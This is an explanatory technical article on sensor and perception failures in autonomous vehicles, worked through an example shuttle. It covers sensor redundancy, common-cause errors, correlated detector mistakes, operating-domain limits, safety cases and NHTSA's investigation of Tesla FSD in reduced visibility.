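| Mud on the camera's lens | No help | Helps if its own lens is clean | Helps if its own lens is clean |
| Dense fog | No help | No help | Little help |
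| Failed image sensor | No help | Helps | Helps |
| No capes in the training data | No help | No help | Helps only if its own training covers capes |
| Fault in the shared braking software | No help | No help | No help |

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort camera, lidar and radar faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus "synergistic" faults that combine several origins. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall under ISO 26262, while environmental ones are triggering conditions under ISO 21448. A team that runs the two analyses separately can therefore overlook a combination, such as a slightly misaligned camera that matters only in rain. Possenti and colleagues also note that sensor-fusion software can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. The shuttle might then run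 for weeks with one working channel while its operator believes it has two.

### Voting rules and their costs

The shuttle needs a rule for whether to brake when its two sensors disagree. In the earlier example, the camera's detector is right 80% of the time, the thermal sensor's is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the shuttle brakes whenever either detector reports a person, it misses a person only when both detectors do, which happens in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of cases. On an empty path, it drives on only when both are right, in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, so it brakes unnecessarily in the other 28%. If it brakes only when both detectors report a person, it misses 28% of people and brakes unnecessarily on 2% of empty paths.

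Which rule is better depends on how often people are there. The table gives the total loss over 1,000 cases, again counting a miss as 10 and a false alarm as 1.

| People present in | Brake if either reports a person | Follow the thermal sensor alone | Brake only if both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 2 | 240 | 550 | 1,410 |
| 1 case in 10 | 272 | 190 | 298 |
| 1 case in 100 | 279 | 109 | 48 |

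Each rule has the lowest loss in one row. Requiring agreement has the lowest loss when people are rare, because nearly every alarm from a single sensor is then false. But a penalty of 10 is low for an injury. If the penalty for a miss were 1,000, braking on either alarm would have the lowest loss even at 1 case in 100, at 477 compared with 2,820 for requiring agreement. The operator has to set these penalties before choosing a rule.

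A third sensor allows a majority vote, which engineers call 2-out-of-3. If the third sensor is also right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the shuttle would miss 4.6% of people and brake on 4.6% of empty paths, because those are the cases where at least two of the three sensors are wrong. Both rates fall between the extremes of the two-sensor rules.

The voter can be a shared weak point. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) describes a design in which three microcontrollers handle the camera, radar and lidar, and a fourth decides by majority vote. If the fourth fails, the system cannot use the sensors even when all three work.

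*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. One of its simplified examples shows why majority voting among sensors appeals to developers. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people. Each miss rate is estimated as $(n_f+1)/(n+2)$, where $n_f$ is the number of misses and $n$ the number of encounters, so that a sensor with no recorded misses doesn't count as perfect. The three rates come to about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, two or more miss the same person about 1.1 times in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate by testing the system as a whole would take about 100,000 stops without a failure, compared with the 1,000 encounters used to test the sensors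 separately.

The saving depends on the sensors' errors being independent, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. Their example of a shared cause of error is a stationary object, which both radar and lidar sometimes fail to separate from the background. If a person standing still made both sensors fail in 1 encounter in 10,000, the majority vote would miss people at least nine times as often as the calculation predicts, however good the camera was.

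A shared cause can also impair both sensing and braking. Werling and colleagues note that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery. On a wet path with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the shuttle would need about 13.3 metres to stop instead of 11.5. This uses up half of its margin when the detector is also likely to detect people late.

### How shared ignorance links two channels

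Two channels can be statistically dependent even when neither affects the other. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen describe how epistemic uncertainty causes this dependence, and they warn that an analyst who mistakes the type of uncertainty may overlook it. For example, two tosses of a coin known to be fair are independent, but if the coin might have two heads, a head on the first toss makes a head on the second more likely because it is evidence about the coin.

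The same reasoning applies to two channels on the shuttle. Suppose each misses 0.1% of people in normal conditions and 5% in a condition the team hasn't recognised, such as a fine drizzle that wets both lenses. The unrecognised condition holds 10% of the time, and within either condition the two channels miss people independently of each other.

1. The average miss rate of one channel is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.
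2. An analyst who assumes independence squares the average and predicts 3.5 joint misses in 100,000.
3. The true rate is the average of the squares, 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.05², or 25 in 100,000. That is seven times the prediction.

The general rule uses a formulation found in Li, who treats the probability of failure as a function $p(\theta)$ of facts $\theta$ that the engineer does not know. If two channels share the same $\theta$ and are otherwise independent, then

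$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[p(\theta)^2] = \left(\mathbb{E}[p(\theta)]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p(\theta))$$

An analyst who squares the average miss rate leaves out the variance. Once one channel has missed someone, the chance that it is drizzling rises from 10% to 85%, and the chance that the other channel misses the same person rises from 0.59% to above 4%. The analyst's underestimate gets proportionally larger with more channels. With three such channels, cubing the average predicts 2 joint misses in 10 million, but the true figure is 125.

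The 10% could describe drizzle that comes and goes, in which case 25 in 100,000 is the long-run rate. It could also describe the team's doubt about a fixed fact, such as a 10% chance that the training data for both channels lacked a common kind of clothing. The real rate of joint misses would then be either 1 in a million or 1 in 400, and 25 in 100,000 is the average of those rates weighted by their probabilities. More tests would show which rate is real, but they would not remove the variation caused by drizzle. If the shuttle stopped running whenever the team recognised drizzle, joint misses in the remaining hours would fall to 1 in a million with the same two sensors.

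### Estimating common causes

Reliability engineers often summarise shared causes in one number, the beta factor. It is the fraction $\beta$ of a channel's failures that come from causes which disable the other channel as well. If each channel fails with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

In the drizzle example, $\beta$, the fraction of misses with a shared cause, would be about 3.7%, which is enough to multiply the joint misses by seven.

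Werling and colleagues note that the dependence in this model and similar ones is hard to estimate because failures are rare. A team that tested the shuttle in 1,000 encounters would have a 78% chance of recording no joint misses, and might then conclude that $\beta$ was zero. Recording ten joint misses would take about 40,000 encounters. The beta factor also averages over conditions, so the operator cannot tell from it when the channels fail together.

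Where engineers can identify the shared cause, Werling and colleagues split the test data by it and estimate each sensor's miss rate separately in each condition. They also keep a factor with a weak effect in the analysis if it acts on more than one sensor. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* that standard fault trees cannot easily include shared causes, because they assume that basic events are independent. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, instead treat weather as affecting both road conditions and lighting, which in turn affect a lidar's misses.

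Engineers still have to find the shared cause, and a badly planned test can miss it. Werling and colleagues simulated a test of how far away a sensor detects a stopped vehicle, varying the vehicle's sideways position, its angle, the speed of the approaching car and the rainfall. Changing one factor at a time, with the others at their low settings, took 100 runs and did not reveal that the angle mattered, because the angle had an effect only at high speed and the runs that changed it were all at low speed. Testing all 16 combinations six times each took 96 runs and revealed the effect. Similarly, if drizzle harmed both channels only after dark, the shuttle's engineers would miss the effect if they tested drizzle only by day and darkness only in dry weather.

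### Networks that make the same mistakes

Even with perfect hardware, two neural networks can miss the same people. Gottschalk and colleagues measured this with the correlation $\rho$ between the errors of two networks, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If two channels have the same small miss rate $p$, they both miss at a rate of about $\rho p + p^2$. In the drizzle example, $\rho$ is just 0.037.

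In experiments, two networks trained on the same small pictures had an error correlation of 0.71 when the pictures showed handwritten letters and about 0.74 when they showed animals and machines. On the letters, each network was wrong about 9% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.8% of the letters, but a correlation of 0.71 implies 6.5%. Using a different network design or different starting values made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate halves of the data lowered the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65 respectively, but also made each network slightly less accurate.

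The correlation between the two networks' errors was close to 1 on the pictures where they were most confident. When both were sure and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too, so neither agreement nor a high score would have revealed the error. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalising networks for making the same errors, but reducing the correlation on the letters below 0.3 lowered average accuracy from 91% to about 72%, a poor trade-off for a pedestrian detector.

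Giving the networks different inputs worked better. When five networks each received a different view of a three-dimensional digit, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. At least three of the five were right on 82% of the digits, compared with the 90% expected if they were independent. The researchers caution that these toy results do not apply directly to camera, lidar and radar, whose differences are more physical than a change of viewing angle. Published correlations for those sensors on real roads are hard to find, and a value measured in dry daylight would not hold in fog.

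Measuring a low correlation between channels' errors itself requires a lot of data. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly demonstrating an automated car's perception to be much safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. With two independent channels, each tested alone, 52 million would be enough. A correlation of only 0.01 would raise the number to about 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough for 52 million to suffice would take roughly as many images as the direct test.

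Shared labels can also cause detectors for different sensors to make the same errors. Suppose annotators mark people in camera images, and engineers use the same marks to train a thermal detector. Anyone the annotators could not make out in the dark would count as background, so the detector would learn to ignore people like the man in the dark coat, even though the shuttle's thermal sensor can pick them up. Labelling the thermal images separately would avoid this, but if both sets of labels follow the same rules, and those rules leave out, say, people in wheelchairs, both detectors would still learn to miss them.

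Werling and colleagues train their radar, lidar and camera channels on independent datasets and check the training tools for errors. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) goes further by pairing a vote among learned models with a fallback that uses simpler algorithms without machine learning. A rule that brakes for any solid object in the path doesn't need training images of capes, but it would probably brake for drifting litter too, replacing some misses with false alarms.

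*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, makes the best case for treating different sensors as nearly independent. It concedes that fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that the two rarely make the same mistake, because bad weather makes a camera miss objects and makes a lidar report objects that aren't there. The argument is sound for some weather, but in the real fog of the Swiss recordings the lidar also missed some objects completely. A developer who assumes that lidar does not miss objects in bad weather will underestimate how often both sensors miss the same object in the conditions where the camera is weakest.

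### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Developers of automated cars disagree about whether a car needs more than one kind of sensor. Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and its robotaxi service, launched in Austin in 2025, runs on cameras alone, according to Electrek (2026). Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, stated the camera-only position in 2019: "Anyone relying on LiDAR is doomed" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, told a conference in January 2026 that self-driving is an AI problem, not a sensor problem, because people drive with their eyes and cars should manage with cameras, according to Crypto News Navigator. On this view, images already contain enough information to drive at least as well as a person. Most remaining errors would then come from ignorance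 rather than noise, and Tesla can reduce that ignorance with data from billions of miles of driving.

Cost also favors camera-only cars. Americans take over 3.6 billion ride-hailing trips a year, and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* argues that serving that market will take millions of vehicles, so the price of each one matters. Contrary Research reports that Tesla claims to need no detailed maps in advance, whereas mapping a new city can take Waymo months. If camera-only cars were even slightly safer than human drivers, putting many more of them on the road could prevent more injuries than a smaller fleet of better-equipped cars.

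Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, answered in a 2026 talk at a start-up school run by the investor Y Combinator. He accepts that people can drive with their eyes, but according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, he argues that camera-only systems can only "approximately match" a human driver, and Waymo wants to do better. On cost, Electrek reports him saying that each of Waymo's six generations of hardware has been drastically cheaper than the last, so today's lidar prices have "a fairly short shelf life". Waymo's planned changes are consistent with his position. Crypto News Navigator reports that the present robotaxi has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, and that its successor will have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo is removing more than half of its cameras, which largely duplicate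 each other, but keeping all three kinds of sensor.

Despite their contrasting slogans, both companies accept that cameras can support driving at about a human level, but they disagree about whether that level is enough. The comparison between cameras and eyes holds only if the chosen cameras capture as much as an eye does, which is least likely at night.

The Swiss recordings favour Waymo, but not decisively. A Tesla engineer could fairly object that part of the gain from extra sensors at night may come from training the camera network on too little data. The objects that annotators could not find in single images, about a third of the final total, are harder to dismiss. A camera-only car would find some of them using video, but no amount of training would let it detect a person who left no trace in any frame.

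Extra sensors need calibration and can fail in their own ways. In one case, a snow-covered camera made a fused detector worse. The companies' road records cannot yet settle whether the extra sensors help. DSHR's Blog (2026) compares Tesla's 380,000 robotaxi miles with a Waymo total more than 500 times as large, and the two fleets also differ in maps, software and routes. A cleaner comparison would replay one fleet's recorded drives through detectors trained with and without lidar and radar, and count the people that only those with both find in time for the car to stop.

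## Narrowing the operating domain

An operator can also keep the same sensors and change where, when or how fast the vehicle drives. The shuttle's operator could suspend the service in fog, fence off the unlit path or lower the top speed. All three limit the operating domain and make detection easier, but for different reasons.

The formula for the noise floor helps to separate them. Let $P(x)$ be how often the camera records image $x$, and $p(x)$ the true probability that a person is there when it does. An ideal model always gives the likelier answer, so its error rate is

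$$R^* = \sum_x P(x)\,\min\{p(x),\,1-p(x)\}$$

Suspending the service in fog changes $P(x)$, because foggy images no longer occur. A fence changes $p(x)$, because the same picture of a hedge is much less likely to contain a person. A lower speed changes the prediction task, because the shuttle no longer has to decide about a person 15 metres away and can wait for a better image.

### Leaving out the fog

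Suppose the shuttle's driving divides into three conditions, with these illustrative figures, and that it meets people equally often in each.

| Condition | Share of driving | People missed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Night | 22% | 1% | 0.22% |
| Fog | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| All driving | 100% | | 1.09% |

Fog accounts for 8% of the driving and 73% of the misses. If the shuttle never drove in fog, the miss rate would fall to 0.32%, because the other two conditions contribute 0.29 percentage points over 92% of the driving (0.29/0.92).

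That figure assumes that the shuttle always detects fog. If one foggy period in ten goes unnoticed, the shuttle still spends 0.8% of its original driving time in fog. The miss rate over the remaining 92.8% of the original driving time is then (0.29% + 0.08%) / 0.928 = 0.40%. Unnoticed fog makes up less than 1% of this driving but accounts for more than a fifth of the misses. If half the foggy periods went unnoticed, the miss rate would be 0.72%.

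Narrowing the operating domain means the shuttle encounters foggy images less often, but the noise in those images is unchanged. An ideal model given a foggy image would be wrong as often as before. Much of the remaining risk depends on how reliably the shuttle's departures from its domain are detected.

The true rate could be lower than 0.40%, because thin fog is easy to overlook and does little harm. It could also be higher, because a dense bank that rolls in within seconds may be hard to detect in time and hard to see through. If the detector missed 30% of people in the unnoticed fog, the overall rate would be 0.57%.

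The team could also make things worse by deleting foggy images from the training set because the shuttle is no longer supposed to drive in fog. The shuttle will still sometimes be in fog, and Panwar and colleagues found that simulated fog harmed a detector far less once it had trained on foggy images. A team that excludes fog from the operating domain should therefore still train on it.

A narrower domain is not always easier. If the business park ran the shuttle only at night and in fog, because people are happy to walk on clear days, the detector would miss 3.4% of the people the shuttle encountered.

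### Fewer people in the same image

On the unlit path, 30 in 100 images that looked like the hedge contained a person, or 3,000 in 10,000. If the operator puts up a fence with a gate that keeps out 49 in every 50 people, the same stretch of path yields 7,000 images of the hedge alone and 60 with a person in front of it. The chance of a person falls from 30% to 0.85%, and so does the noise floor for these images, although the camera, the darkness and the noise in each pixel are unchanged.

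With the earlier penalties of 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the fence lowers the total loss from 7,000 to 600 but raises the number of missed people from zero to 60. Before the fence goes up, the best model brakes for every image and stops needlessly 7,000 times. With the fence, the chance of a person is below 1 in 11, the threshold above which braking has the lower expected loss, so the model never brakes and misses everyone who got past the gate.

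With a penalty of 1,000 for a miss, the model would brake whenever the chance exceeded about 0.1%. It would still stop for every hedge, so the fence would not change its behaviour on this path. An operator who relies on keeping people out therefore has to decide what the shuttle should do about the few who get in, such as a child who finds a gap.

The camera cannot detect that this limit has failed, because its images look the same whether the gate is open or shut. A contact switch could detect an open gate, but finding a hole in the fence would take an inspection.

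### Slower vehicles and nearer people

At speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and braking deceleration $a$, a vehicle needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. Take a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², twice as hard as the shuttle does. At 50 km/h it needs 6.9 metres to react and 16.1 to brake, or about 23 metres in all. At 30 km/h it needs 4.2 and 5.8, or about 10 metres.

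The relevant case is a person at the stopping distance, because the car cannot stop for anyone nearer. In the camera described earlier, with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall spans 89 pixels in height at 23 metres and 204 at 10 metres. The image at 10 metres is 2.3 times as tall and covers more than five times the area. If the car's headlamps are the only light, each pixel also collects about five times as many photons, because the light reaching a person inside the beam falls off as the inverse square of the distance.

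Slowing the shuttle from 25 to 15 km/h cuts its stopping distance from 11.5 metres to 5. The man in the dark coat, 15 metres away, would be just as invisible in the first image. But the shuttle could travel 10 metres before it had to brake instead of 3.5, which would take 2.4 seconds instead of half a second. At 30 images a second, the camera would take 72 images in that time instead of 15, and he might well walk into the headlamp beam before the last of them. A 2-kilometre loop would take 8 minutes instead of just under 5, not counting stops.

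Measurements on real sensors support the idea that nearness helps. Adee and colleagues divided the area around a test car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and used about 20,000 labelled instances, recorded mostly on highways near Stuttgart, to estimate the share of objects that the car's lidar system missed in each cell. The system missed a smaller share of objects near the car. The miss rate also varied with direction and was slightly higher in front of the car and to its right.

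Vassilev and colleagues combine distance and speed in one test, mainly in simulation. Several detectors look for a stop sign, and the approach counts as safe if their average confidence passes a threshold while the car is still farther from the sign than its stopping distance. They found that fog and a low sun degraded detection most, and that greater distance made the effects worse. At 30 mph (48 km/h) with a one-second reaction, they put the stopping distance at 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. If the detectors' average confidence passed the threshold 30 metres from the sign, the approach would therefore be safe on the dry road but not on the wet one. By the same formula, a car would have to slow to about 32 km/h on the wet road to stop within 26 metres, so a speed limit must account for the road surface to hold the task constant.

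### Writing the domain down

Engineers need to state these limits precisely enough for a machine to check them. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines the operating domain in J3016 much as ISO does. Its definition includes any traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

J3016 also specifies who has to act when conditions leave the domain. At Level 2 (partial automation), the driver watches the road throughout and has to recognise the problem. At Level 3, the system has to recognise it and ask the driver to take over. At Level 4, the system has to reach a safe state on its own. The shuttle has no driver, so it belongs at Level 4.

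ISO 34503 (2023) provides a common hierarchy for describing an operating domain. Its main headings are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). The shuttle's limits fit under these headings as follows.

| Heading | Limit for the shuttle | Why it helps | What could report an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Fenced paths only | People are rarer | A switch on each gate |
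| Environmental conditions | Visibility of at least 100 metres | Fewer noisy images | A visibility meter |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight only | Fewer noisy images | A light meter |
| Dynamic elements | Top speed of 15 km/h | People are nearer when the shuttle has to decide | The speedometer |

The speed limit is the easiest to enforce because the shuttle can control its own speed but not the fog. A rain limit in millimetres an hour is more useful than "light rain" because a computer can compare it with a sensor reading. The team also has to decide whether to list permitted or forbidden conditions. Smoke from a garden bonfire would probably be on neither list, so only a list of permitted conditions would keep the shuttle out of it.

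### A small domain with a complete safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They chose an operating domain they call "minimalistic". They wanted a complete, public example that other researchers could examine and reuse, and a small domain suits that aim because every added condition needs its own argument.

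They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Engineers first write safety requirements for the machine learning component based on the operating domain. They then derive requirements for the data, collect it, train the model, test it on data not used in training, and finally test the whole system in the specified domain. They therefore don't need to collect images or run tests for conditions outside the domain, such as fog, but there must still be a way to keep the system from operating in those conditions.

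Narrowing the domain let Borg and colleagues complete a safety argument from the system's safety requirements down to the test results. The method still calls for 34 items of evidence, and they report that even this minimal domain produced a large safety case. They offer it as a starting point for research on extending a domain, and the effort it took suggests that a team should extend one in small steps.

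The simulator limits what the example can establish. Borg and colleagues found that synthetic images particularly limit the validity of the negative examples, which are pictures without pedestrians. Evidence about false alarms is therefore weaker than evidence about misses, since real streets have more varied hedges, bins and shadows than simulated ones. The engineers also control the simulated weather, so they never encounter unexpected fog.

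SMIRK checks for inputs unlike its training data while it runs. This check is useful when the model lacks relevant training examples, and it might have flagged the woman in the cape, but it is poor at detecting noise. An image from the dark path would resemble thousands of other dark images in the training set, so the check could accept it even though nobody could find the man in it. The shuttle would need a light meter to detect that it was too dark.

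### Detecting an exit

A visibility meter at the depot would be a cheap way to detect fog, but it measures the air in one place, and fog may lie only on the low stretch beside a pond. Because the shuttle follows a fixed route, it could instead compare its camera's view of posts beside the path with their appearance in clear air. A post 50 metres away that kept only 22% of its contrast would indicate a visibility of about 100 metres. Mud on the lens would produce a similar reading, but that error is safe because a shuttle with a muddy lens should not be driving normally either. If the shuttle had a lidar, the false points that fog droplets create near the vehicle would also be evidence of fog, even though they make people harder to detect.

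The fog detector, whatever its design, is another classifier with its own aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A network trained to recognise fog may have had no training examples of smoke or of low sun on a wet windscreen. The team also has to trade missed fog against false alarms.

Suppose the fog detector catches 90% of the fog and wrongly reports fog in 2% of other driving. The shuttle loses 9% of its service, 7.2% to real fog and 1.8% to false alarms, and misses 0.40% of people. A more sensitive setting might catch 98% of the fog but wrongly report it in 10% of other driving. The miss rate would fall only to 0.33%, while lost service would rise to 17%, and more than half the stoppages would be false alarms. If passengers complained, the operator would be tempted to lower the sensitivity again.

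The detector's delay matters as much as its accuracy. If it takes five seconds to recognise a fog bank, a shuttle at full speed will have driven 35 metres into the fog, three times its stopping distance.

### The safe response and the lost service

Once the shuttle detects that it has left its operating domain, it must respond safely without a driver. Stopping on the spot is simple, but it leaves passengers on an unlit path in fog and obstructs cyclists. The shuttle could instead slow to 10 km/h, where it needs less than 3 metres to stop, and continue to the next stop. Fog with a visibility of 100 metres leaves 86% of the contrast at 5 metres, so the detector would get a far better image. Travelling 300 metres would take under two minutes. In fog too thick even for this, the shuttle would have to stop where it was.

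Excluding fog removes 8% of the service hours, even with a perfect fog detector. Excluding night as well would lower the miss rate to 0.10% and remove 30% of the hours. An hour of fog has ten times as many misses as an hour of night driving, so fog is the obvious condition to exclude first.

Suspending the shuttle in fog may be a greater loss than the share of hours lost would imply. Fog is common in the early morning, when commuters want the shuttle. Some of them will instead walk along the same unlit path or drive through the same fog, and the shuttle's miss rate does not include what happens to them. The operator has to weigh these losses against the price of a sensor that works in fog.

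### Tesla and reduced visibility

The best-documented dispute about detecting poor conditions concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026, it closed that evaluation with the findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and opened a deeper engineering analysis.

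In the terms used for the shuttle, NHTSA is mainly investigating whether FSD detects a domain exit in time. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to identify when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. The alleged defect is that this system fails to do so in reduced visibility.

By March 2026 the agency had linked the problem to nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA's concerns included glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

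An alert just before impact is of little use. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres in a second. Vassilev and colleagues put the typical reaction time of human drivers at between half a second and 2 seconds, so a driver warned one second before a collision might not brake at all.

Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA remains concerned about both the original and updated versions. The agency also believes that Tesla's internal limits on data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, and it is analysing six more recent incidents. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the earlier stage.

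These findings are serious, but nine crashes do not give a failure rate without the number of miles that FSD drove in glare, fog or dust. The crashes are also a selected group, because when the system warned a driver in time and the driver took over, there was usually no crash to report. The findings do not establish that radar would have prevented any of these collisions. They are consistent with a common cause, since glare that hides the vehicle ahead from the cameras could also impair a warning system that depends on the same cameras.

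On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several would serve as a checklist for any team that relies on a domain limit. Tesla has to list the visibility conditions that FSD recognises and drives through, those in which it hands over to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. It also has to state how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, then to alert the driver, and then to disengage.

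NHTSA also asks for evidence that bears on whether the warning system's failures come from noise or from ignorance. It requests the number of training examples with fog, glare and airborne dust, the threshold at which the system triggers, and counts of its correct and incorrect decisions. Few examples of dust would suggest ignorance, while a high threshold would suggest that Tesla had accepted late warnings in exchange for fewer false ones. NHTSA asks what Tesla gave up when it reduced false detections and needless braking. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

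The letter's definition of reduced visibility depends on the car's equipment. It covers only conditions the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne obscurants. According to a footnote, wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlamps may deal with darkness. The same rain could count as reduced visibility for a car with no wiper in front of its camera.

NHTSA also asks Tesla whether two public posts match the system's capabilities. One, by Elon Musk, says that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and the other, by the company, says that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. Drivers' beliefs about the domain matter because the driver is the fallback at Level 2, and a driver who thinks the domain has no boundary has little reason to watch for one.

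Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including its account of each crash, its strategy for alerting drivers, its changes to the system and the trade-off with false alarms. Chakraborty (2026) reported in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* that NHTSA has to carry out an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall. Public reports up to early December 2026 showed neither a recall nor a decision to close the case.

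## Testing whether a failure comes from noise or ignorance

NHTSA has asked Tesla how many of its training examples contain fog, glare or dust. That count could be a clue to why the warning system failed, but it cannot establish the cause. Engineers who have a detector and its recordings can test the cause directly. Suppose the shuttle's detector missed 400 people over a winter of night driving. The operator wants to know how many a thermal camera would have detected, and how many the existing camera would have detected with better training.

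### More data from the same camera

The team can train the detector on more and more images from the same camera and plot the error rate. Extra images should reduce only the errors caused by ignorance, so the error rate at which the curve flattens is an estimate of the noise floor.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose the error rate is 4% with 10,000 training images and 3% with 20,000. If the excess error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the curve approaches 2%. If it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the curve approaches 0.6%. A third run with 40,000 images would give 2.5% in the first case and 2.3% in the second. On a test set of 10,000 images, chance alone shifts a rate of 2.5% by about 0.16 points in either direction, so the third run would barely help distinguish the two cases.

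A curve that really is flat may still not have reached the noise floor. The network may be too small to use what the extra images contain, which the team can check by training a larger one on the same data. The images may also all lack the same thing. For example, another 50,000 pictures of the path in winter would teach the detector little about capes. Bickford Smith and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that how much uncertainty more data would remove depends on the loss function, the learning method and the way the team gathers the data. A plateau is therefore specific to the training setup and the source of images as well as the camera.

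When a source carries no information about the question, as in Young's construction, ignorance does not fall on average and can rise. In one simulation it rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of examples increased from 2 to 32. A significant fall therefore shows that the source is useful, but a flat curve may only mean that learning is slow. Young turned this into a statistical test that gave the right answer in all 20 trials. The test requires a simulation in which the true probabilities are known.

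### Labelling the same frames with a reference sensor

The operator could mount a thermal camera on one shuttle for a few weeks as a reference. Annotators would mark the people in each frame twice, as the annotators of the Swiss recordings did, first from the ordinary image alone and then with the thermal image beside it. Comparing their marks with the detector's output would suggest a cause for each failure.

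| Annotators, camera only | Annotators, camera and thermal | Detector, camera only | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the person | Find the person | Misses | Ignorance |
| Miss | Find the person | Misses | Noise for this camera |
| Miss | Find the person | Finds the person | The image holds a trace that people overlook |
| Miss | Miss | Misses | The test does not count this person |

Suppose the annotators find 150 of the 400 missed people in the ordinary images and the other 250 only with the thermal images. Better training should recover many of the 150. Detecting the 250 may require a new sensor, but a few of them may also be cases of ignorance, because a network can combine faint differences across hundreds of pixels that a person would not notice. If annotators can replay the video while the detector gets single frames, they will find people whom no model could find from the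 detector's inputs, and those misses will be wrongly attributed to ignorance. The thermal camera also has blind spots, so the list of 400 is probably too short.

Teams without a reference sensor often use disagreement between annotators instead. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes it as something to compare noise estimates against. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, use it to split a network's error into noise and ignorance. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. They treat the distribution of labels for each photograph as the true probabilities, calculate the loss that even an ideal model would have, and count the rest as ignorance, which came to 69% of the total loss.

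On other image collections, in fields such as microscopy and tree identification, the typical share was 59% when the networks learned from one label per image and 37% when they learned from all the annotators' answers. Changing only the training labels therefore removed a good part of the ignorance.

This method suits photographs that look ambiguous, but it would fail on the dark path. Fifty people shown one of the hedge images would probably all answer "nobody", so their disagreement would be zero, although 30 in 100 such images contain a person. Only a reference sensor, or some other record of who was there, would reveal the noise.

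### Training with and without the second sensor

A more direct test of a sensor's value is to train one detector on ordinary images alone and another on the same images plus thermal images taken at the same moments, then run both on people who were not in the training data. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people at night, the two-sensor detector finds 90 whom the camera-only detector misses and misses 20 whom the camera-only detector finds, for a net gain of 70 people.

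Two more training runs would show whether to trust the measured gain from adding thermal images. The first would train a second camera-only detector with different random starting values. The two camera-only detectors will disagree about some people, and the gain has to exceed that variation. The second would train the two-sensor network on thermal images from the wrong moments, which contain no information about the scene. Because this network is larger than the camera-only one, the run would show how much of the gain comes from its size.

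A real gain from adding the thermal camera shows that it helps, but not that the failures with the ordinary camera alone came from noise. The thermal camera might also compensate for a gap in the training pictures, since a woman in a cape appears as a warm shape in a thermal image. More pictures of capes might have filled that gap more cheaply. Annotators could see her in the ordinary image, so their marks can distinguish this kind of failure from one caused by noise.

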